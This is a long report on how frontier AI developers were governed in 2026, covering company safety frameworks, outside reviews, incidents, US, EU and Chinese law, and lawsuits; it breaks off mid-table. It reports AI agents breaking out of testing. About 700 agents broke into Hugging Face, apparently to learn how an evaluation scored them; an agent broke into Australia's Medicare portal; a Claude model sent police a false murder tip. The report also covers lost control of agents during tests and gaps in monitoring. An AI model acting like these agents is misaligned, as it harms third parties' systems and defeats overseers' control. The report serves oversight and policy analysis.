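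OpenAI loosened its safety rules in April 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Under the new rules, it would consider releasing a high-risk model with suitable precautions, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI moved to tighten its rules. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

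Small changes in wording can matter too. On 8 July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research. It made clear that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up progress but other factors offset the gain, leaving the overall pace steady, because the threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration. This reading is defensible, but it makes the threshold harder to reach.

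METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later assessed Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, a week after that revision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In November Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In a filing with the US securities regulator the next day, it stated that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall progress and what it expected from future models.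 Zinner points out that both can be true, but the difference affects when outside review is required. Anthropic's policy requires outside review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that the company has concluded is over the threshold. For other reports, the policy requires it only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks.

California's SB 53 can hold a large developer to its published framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary ones. A promise that appears only in a voluntary document may not be legally enforceable. When OpenAI (2026) announced its compliance document in May, it explained that its Preparedness Framework also includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

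### Weights, knowledge, staff and money

Developers can make these decisions because they hold the model weights and run the computers. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A government agency would first have to learn what was happening and then order OpenAI to stop it.

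Developers also know about a model before anyone else and can limit what others find out later. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed METR a private version of its Risk Report and a great deal of other confidential data. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

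Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a plausible concern when the subject is how to do AI research faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, including much of its uncertainty. It had what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, but readers have to take its conclusions largely on trust.

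This sort of review is the closest thing to an independent assessment of a developer's safety work and goes much deeper than reading published policies, but it needs the developer's consent. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers to know how tests can mislead, have no financial interest in the company, and not get all their income from firms like it. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

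Public bodies have far fewer people and much less money than the companies. Anthropic promises to show its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, five times the number of people in the European Commission's AI safety unit. CAISI receives $10 million a year, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives about $80 million.

Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that the company took in $17 billion that quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million. That means it spent about $17.6 billion, or roughly $8 million an hour. At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget in about 75 minutes and the British institute's in about ten hours. Anthropic's total covers everything from salaries to running models for customers, so this does not compare safety budgets, but it suggests that Anthropic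 can outbid both institutes for a good engineer.

### Access by invitation: Project Glasswing

Anthropic's handling of Mythos in April 2026 is the main example of a company deciding privately who may use a powerful model. It chose the Project Glasswing partners and set their terms, and no federal statute required it to consult anyone about its choices. Partners could look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Everyone else had to wait for access or hope that a partner would find the flaws in the software they used.

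There was a good case for this. General release would have helped attackers as well as defenders, and keeping the model in-house would not have helped anyone fix flaws. But Anthropic's choice also created work for people who had no part in it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

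The written frameworks give the companies wide discretion to make arrangements like this. Google DeepMind can skip its usual assessment of dangerous capabilities before giving a model to a small number of trusted testers, if its governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic can exempt trusted users from some of the filters that block dangerous requests. Its Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major partnership contracts, but only for consistency with the company's policy. An organisation that Anthropic excludes from such an arrangement has no obvious body to appeal to.

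### Who knew what, and when

The incidents of 2026 show how much outsiders depend on developers for information, and also how little the developers themselves sometimes knew.

Months before the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI employees told management that new models were not being adequately monitored during tests, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). The employees were told that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. Engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant. In its August announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools, which partly supports the employees' warning.

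METR investigated the break-in and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. An inquiry like this gives the public a second account of what happened, but it depends on the developer's records, which METR has no power to demand. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

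The Australian case raises harder questions about disclosure. According to Görgen, who draws on press reports, an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a public mailbox. A few days later it published its own protocol for reporting incidents, along with a list of incidents that omitted the Medicare case. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then revealed the breach.

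The government therefore learned of the intrusion at least ten weeks after it happened, and between ten days and six weeks after OpenAI knew. Görgen accuses the company of concealment. A company may need time to establish what its agent did before it notifies anyone, which could explain part of the delay. The omission from the list is much harder to explain that way, because OpenAI had already told the Australians. The company has since apologised.

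In other cases OpenAI did not disclose incidents because it had not noticed them. In the middle of the year, its agents accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it in September. A strict duty to report incidents would have shortened the wait in Australia, but only better monitoring, or more outsiders with the means to look for such incidents, could have helped here.

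Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 9 October. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, in July, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026). Anthropic assessed the overall impact itself, described it as minimal, and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The White House responded that reporting such incidents was "not optional", according to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

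### Dissent inside the company

Employees are often the only people who understand a problem but have no part in deciding to keep quiet about it. Anthropic's policy gives them some protection. Staff can report breaches anonymously, the board gets quarterly updates on the reports, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. How much these measures help still depends on what managers do with a warning.

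On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

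The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule by telling an outside evaluator something it ought to know. Judging the case would require seeing the messages, the rule and how OpenAI had treated similar conduct before. But even if OpenAI was within its rights, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators, who depend on employees being frank.

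The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this, telling The Next Web that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders can read OpenAI's framework, but they can't easily check how many people are carrying it out.

### Investors, suppliers, customers and competitors

Investors can limit a developer by refusing to fund it, and securities law requires a company selling shares to tell them about serious risks. Anthropic's announcement about its research threshold appeared in a filing for investors. Görgen notes that about 80 of the 261 pages in the company's prospectus cover risk factors, including catastrophic risks to humanity. A misleading prospectus can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so investors may get firmer statements than readers of a voluntary policy. But investors'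 interests are narrower than the public's, and a profitable model that mainly endangers other people could still look like a good investment.

Suppliers of computing power influence developers in a different way. Fortune's report on the third quarter put Anthropic's future spending commitments at about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A developer with commitments that large needs revenue to meet them, which makes a long pause more expensive, regardless of what its framework requires. A cloud company could also refuse to run a developer's model if its contract allowed that, but it would be turning away one of its largest customers.

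Customers can leave if a model is unreliable or if the developer cuts off access without warning. But they have little reason to leave over risks to other people, and customers who want fewer restrictions may push a developer to weaken its safeguards.

Competitors do the most to limit what a company can do alone, but they can also lead it to accept more risk. Google DeepMind's framework treats the added risk of a release as likely to be low if an equally capable model with weaker protections is already available. That may be correct for any single release, but if several companies reason this way, each can justify its release by pointing to the others, and the total risk may rise without any of them deciding to raise it. Competition could sometimes help, since Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards where it can do so at similar cost, though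 the promise does not oblige it to delay a model in the meantime.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has asked governments to intervene. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. In the same month, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before.

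## What the law requires of frontier developers

As of December 2026, the most important laws binding American frontier developers are California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and China has rules for any company that offers a chatbot to the public there. The American and European laws mostly require companies to assess risks, publish what they do about them and report accidents. Only China requires companies to pass an official check before launch.

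### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a report by the day it releases a new model, on matters including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its assessment of catastrophic risks and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. It must review its safety framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

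The act requires a developer's framework to cover certain topics, including the company's risk thresholds, its security for unreleased weights and its handling of risks from internal use. It does not set a level of safety that a model has to reach. The company decides what to commit to on each topic, so it can limit what it has to comply with by promising little.

The law defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

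Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Because the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, the act's provision on models that deceive their developer was probably the only one that could have required OpenAI to report it, and lawyers could argue either way about whether that provision applied.

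A large developer must send the same office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months, and these summaries are not made public.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the act. The penalties apply to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone would not deter a company of that size, though a developer might still care about being found in breach, particularly if it is selling shares.

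SB 53 also protects employees whose work involves critical safety risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so these provisions would not clearly protect an employee who reported a concern to one.

### New York's RAISE Act

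New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. In an accompanying memorandum, she complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

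The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought New York's act close to California's. They cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, which was the only provision in either state that would have made it illegal to release a model because it was too dangerous.

New York's amended RAISE Act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act uses the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. Its main requirements, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, are that developers file disclosures, publish detailed risk management documents and report safety incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

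New York has also given its Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator of banks and insurers, broad powers to write and enforce rules under the RAISE Act. The department could add detail through those rules without new legislation, so developers cannot yet know how demanding the law will be. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* advises companies to work out before January whether the act covers them.

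### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Systemic risk means, roughly, a danger from the most capable models that could spread widely through the EU's economy or society. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The rules apply to any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

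Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open models are exempt from the first two duties. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there.

If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must do more. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model meets or will meet the threshold. It must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must secure the model and its hardware, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Unlike SB 53, the AI Act requires the provider to reduce risk regardless of what it has promised, although it gives the provider much of the discretion over how.

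These duties began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. Gao Ya (2026), writing for the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes the powers the Commission gained then. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, Article 92 lets it demand access to the model and evaluate it. Article 93 allows it to require safeguards or, in serious cases, to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Under Article 101 it can impose fines.

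The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so it applies to the largest developers. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that the power to evaluate covers models before release. That is doubtful for a model still in development, because the act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The power to restrict or recall a model already on sale is much clearer.

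Later amendments have not weakened any of this. The AI Omnibus package postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. According to Gao, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on time.

### China's check before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, have no threshold for computing power. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, with the strictest duties for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes general chatbots. Providers of these services must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launch. The measures do not cover companies that only do research or only use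 a model internally.

Although this is formally a filing rather than a licence, in practice a company cannot safely open a chatbot to the public until officials have accepted the file, and they can ask for changes first. Much of the assessment concerns what the model will say. Official guidance published in 2024 told providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to show that at least 90% of answers were acceptable in a sample of 1,000. The guidance covers discrimination and privacy as well as political content, but a model that is good at breaking into computers could still pass.

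China's Cyberspace Administration had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025, so the procedure does not stop most products from reaching the market. But it does let the state decide on a model before the public can use it, which neither SB 53 nor the AI Act does. Officials can suspend the service of a provider that breaks the rules and impose fines under other laws, including up to 5% of turnover for serious breaches of the personal information law.

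| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Publish and follow a framework; publish model reports; report incidents | California attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Similar, plus filed disclosures and 72-hour incident reports | Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
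| AI Act, in force | Providers of models on the EU market; presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Notify, test, reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal or recall |
| China's Interim Measures, in force | Public generative AI services; no threshold for computing power | Security assessment and filing before launch for services that can shape opinion | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |

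### One model from training to release

Suppose Larkmoor, the imaginary developer, has yearly revenue of $10 billion and plans to launch its model on 1 March 2027. Training starts on 1 September 2026 and uses 3 × 10^26 operations, spread evenly over 90 days. The model passes the EU's compute threshold after three days and the American one after 30.

1. **1 September: training starts.** Larkmoor needs no permit. It becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 immediately, because it intends to pass 10^26 operations, and it must have a published framework. If it plans to sell the model in the EU, it already knows that the model will pass the threshold there, so it should notify the Commission by the middle of the month.
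2. **December: staff begin using the model.** California requires Larkmoor to follow what its framework promises about internal use and to send the Office of Emergency Services its periodic summaries. No law requires it to ask anyone's permission.
3. **20 January: a test goes wrong.** An agent leaves its test environment and copies files from another company's server. Nobody is hurt. California and New York probably do not require a report, unless the agent deceived Larkmoor in the way their laws describe. The EU's duty to report serious incidents may not apply either, since the model is not yet on the market. The other company can still sue.
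4. **1 March: the launch.** Larkmoor must have published its model report in California and met New York's rules on disclosure. For the EU it needs its documentation, test results, risk assessment and training-data summary in order. It can then launch on all three markets without waiting for approval. To offer a chatbot to the public in mainland China, it would first have to complete the filing.
5. **After 1 March.** Larkmoor must report qualifying incidents and keep following its framework. The Commission can demand information, test the model and, in a serious case, have it withdrawn from the EU.

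California and New York can therefore punish Larkmoor for launching without the required documents or for breaking its own rules, but these acts don't give any agency in either state the power to block the launch. In 2026 federal officials delayed models by using powers that Congress had granted for other purposes. A court could also stop a release, but only if someone sued and convinced it that general law justified doing so.

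### The law that applies to every company

A developer owes the same basic duties as any other business. Negligence law makes a company pay if it fails to take reasonable care and someone suffers harm as a result. In a well-known judgment of 1947 about a drifting barge, the American judge Learned Hand reduced the test to a formula. A precaution is required if

B < P × L,

where B is its cost, P the probability of the accident without it, and L the loss. If better monitoring would cost $2 million and prevent a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, then P × L is $5 million, and leaving it out is negligent.

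For frontier AI, nobody knows the probability of harm, P, with any precision. A court may look instead at whether the company foresaw the danger, and developers have written a great deal about the dangers of their own models. *California SB 53* (2025) also states in its legislative findings that collective safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

Negligence claims have limits, though. Courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses, which are the main result of many cyberattacks. Damages from a large enough disaster could also exceed what any company can pay, which would make the threat of a lawsuit a weaker deterrent. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which a group of nonprofits filed against five developers in November, quotes a warning in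 Anthropic's share prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

Product liability can apply even when the maker was careful, if the product's design was defective or its warnings inadequate. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character Technologies to proceed, at least where they concerned the design of its app rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. In the EU the question is mostly settled, because the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly includes software.

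A single lawsuit can combine several of these claims. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a woman, suing as Doe, who alleges that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her. She had reported him to OpenAI, which called her complaint "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing to restrict his account. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and violation of California's Unfair Competition Law.

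Consumer protection law prohibits misleading or unfair business practices, and public officials can enforce it without first identifying an injured customer. On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation under the state's consumer law. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants the court to hold Altman personally liable.

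Anti-hacking law is poorly suited to cases where an AI agent breaks into a computer. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally and without authorisation. The law does not recognise an agent as having intentions of its own, and its developer may not have known what the agent was doing. A prosecutor would have a stronger case against a person who told an agent to attack, or perhaps against a company that knew of an attack and let it continue.

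### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used consumer protection and nuisance law to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office had opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI Group PBC and the nonprofit that oversees it, the OpenAI Foundation.

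The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with models it knew to be dangerous, and tested them with too little supervision in an environment with known kinds of weakness. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

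The first legal claim rests on the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, and Bonta alleges that these assurances were misleading. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the gap may come from different ways of counting. If most of it does not, the gap is strong evidence for the claim of deception.

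The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine against unreasonable interference with rights that a community shares, such as the use of a road. Bonta argues that anyone with an internet-connected computer now has to bear the cost of protecting it from OpenAI's experiments. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance verdict against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers, so the doctrine can reach a modern industry. But lead paint was in a great many houses, while Hugging Face says the intrusion there reached five customer datasets. OpenAI could argue that the harm fell on particular businesses and not on the public.

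The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. SB 53 may still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. SB 53's usefulness to the state depends on whether OpenAI broke any policies in the legal compliance document that the act requires it to follow.

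OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also reported Pusateri as saying that since July OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, among other steps. He promised to keep working with Attorney General Bonta. Bonta disputes that OpenAI has been open, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with published material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

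Pusateri's reply is somewhat persuasive on reasonable care, since Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents. It is a weak answer to the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told people about its own testing.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and give up any resulting profits. He also seeks up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties could reach 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. But a court could instead count each misleading statement as a violation. In a case about surgical implants, California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson at $1,250 per violation, because the courts counted some 240,000 misleading communications.

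A court order to change the company's practices may matter more than the money. It could set conditions for testing unreleased models, a stage that SB 53 mostly leaves to the company's framework and the AI Act largely exempts. A judge would then be writing safety rules for one developer, with help from both sides' experts but without a regulator's staff.

The case is in its early stages, and the allegations remain unproven. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that Bonta explained the filing in his weekly newsletter on 22 November. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive a lawsuit, so OpenAI's formal answer is not due before the middle of December.

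The nonprofits' suit asks for broader court orders. It names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and the plaintiffs argue that none of these companies can reliably control the systems it is building. The plaintiffs also rely on the Unfair Competition Law, but private parties have to show that they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this test by showing that it diverted staff time to deal with the practice. Even if the plaintiffs meet the test, they would have to persuade a judge to restrain most of the American industry because of harms that have largely not happened yet.

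### Enforcement so far

The Commission has used its new powers sooner than many people expected, though only the mildest of them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients and two lines of inquiry, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. A company that gives misleading answers risks the full fine.

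In September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also described the act as "fully enforced". The Commission's powers were fully in force, but on 2 December Mätzler still treated the August requests as the sign that active enforcement had begun.

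A recall would need solid evidence, and the Commission has few people to gather it. It also depends on companies to tell it what has gone wrong. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. The Commission has since opened channels for complaints from the public, businesses that build on the models, and whistleblowers, which may help.

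In the United States, enforcement has come mainly from state attorneys general using older laws. Besides California's case over the break-in, at least eight states are suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, as Boone reported. These cases involve far more states than have passed frontier AI laws, but the claims have not reached judgment. None of the actions described here has led to a fine under SB 53 or the AI Act, and no fine is possible under the RAISE Act until next year.

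### The federal effort to override state laws

States set many of these requirements because Congress has not acted, but President Trump wants to limit state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". In the order he objected to "50 discordant" state regimes, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and officials to look for ways to withhold some federal broadband money from states that have such laws. He also called for a bill to override conflicting state laws.

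The companies' concern is reasonable, because fifty different sets of deadlines and definitions would take up a lot of lawyers' time without making any model safer. But the order created no federal rules to replace the state ones, so if SB 53 were struck down, developers would no longer have to meet its requirements.

The order cannot override a state law by itself, because pre-emption requires a federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In court, the Justice Department could argue that a law such as SB 53 unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from other states. A claim that SB 53 violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak may be more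 likely to succeed. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to publish reports on how they handled certain kinds of content.

As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Hochul signed New York's amendments more than three months after Trump's order. The amendments copied much of California's law, which reduced some of the inconsistency between state laws that Trump had complained of in the order. Congress could still pre-empt both laws. Until it does, developers have to prepare for New York's rules to take effect on 1 January.

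## Is AI less regulated than a sandwich shop?

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, often says that AI is less regulated than sandwiches. He leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for binding safety rules. *The Economist* published the comparison in June 2026. The comparison makes a factual claim, which anyone can check against the rules for food and other products, and also suggests that AI companies ought to face similar rules.

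### Where the comparison comes from

Another scientist had used the line by at least 12 September 2023. *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree* (Taylor, 2023) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell telling a London technology festival that "even sandwiches are much more regulated than AI systems". Russell wanted governments to ban certain behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself or hacking into computers, and to immediately remove from the market any system that broke the ban. He also wanted its developer fined 10% of annual revenue, more than three times the maximum percentage that the EU's AI Act sets for providers of general-purpose models.

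Tegmark made a related demand in Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, an interview from the same month. He called for "an FDA for AI", after the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that decides whether a new drug may go on sale. He had added the comparison with sandwiches by December 2025, when his Future of Life Institute graded eight AI companies on safety. Davies (2025) used the phrase in a headline on 3 December, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*. Two days later Fortune (2025) quoted a stronger version, in which AI is "less regulated than sandwiches—basically not regulated at all". In the institute's announcement, Tegmark compared the companies with restaurants.

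He told the fullest version on 30 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. In Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches*, he imagines opening a sandwich shop in New York. A health inspector finds 18 rats in the kitchen and forbids him to sell sandwiches. He replies that he will instead release an AI girlfriend for 11-year-olds, an AI that can make bioweapons for terrorists, and superintelligent robots he doesn't know how to control. The inspector has to admit that all of this is legal.

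Others have compared AI with different products. *We regulate taco carts more than artificial intelligence* (2025), a commentary in the Albany newspaper Times Union, pointed out that a taco seller in New York needs a licence, a food safety course and an inspection. In October 2026 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC that cartons of milk and washing machines face more safety rules than AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft president says milk faces more regulation than AI* (2026). Milk is a good example because, under the model rules that American states follow, officials inspect dairy farms at least every six months and every tanker load of raw milk has to pass a test for antibiotics. Washing machines are a weaker example, at least in the United States, where no agency has to approve their safety before sale and many of the electrical safety standards are voluntary.

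### Seven questions about nine cases

The table applies the same seven questions to six ordinary products and to a frontier model under three sets of laws. The sandwich shop's duties come from the Food Code, model rules that the FDA publishes and most states have adopted in some version, and its fines are New York City's. The rules for the other ordinary products are US federal law unless otherwise noted. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) car safety, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) toys.

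| | Is the seller licensed? | Approval or tests before sale? | Binding safety standards? | Inspections? | Must harm be reported? | Can an agency order withdrawal? | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich shop | Yes | Inspection of the kitchen, not the sandwiches | Yes | Yes, normally every six months | Yes, apparent outbreaks | Yes, by closing the shop | $200 to $2,000 per violation; closure |
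| New drug | Maker registers; states license pharmacies | Yes, FDA approval after trials in people | Yes | Yes, of factories | Yes, serious unexpected reactions within 15 days | Yes, by withdrawing approval | Seizure, fines, prison |
| Airliner | Yes | Yes, FAA approval of the design and of each aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes, listed failures within 24 hours | Yes, by grounding | Normally up to $75,000 per violation; loss of certificates |
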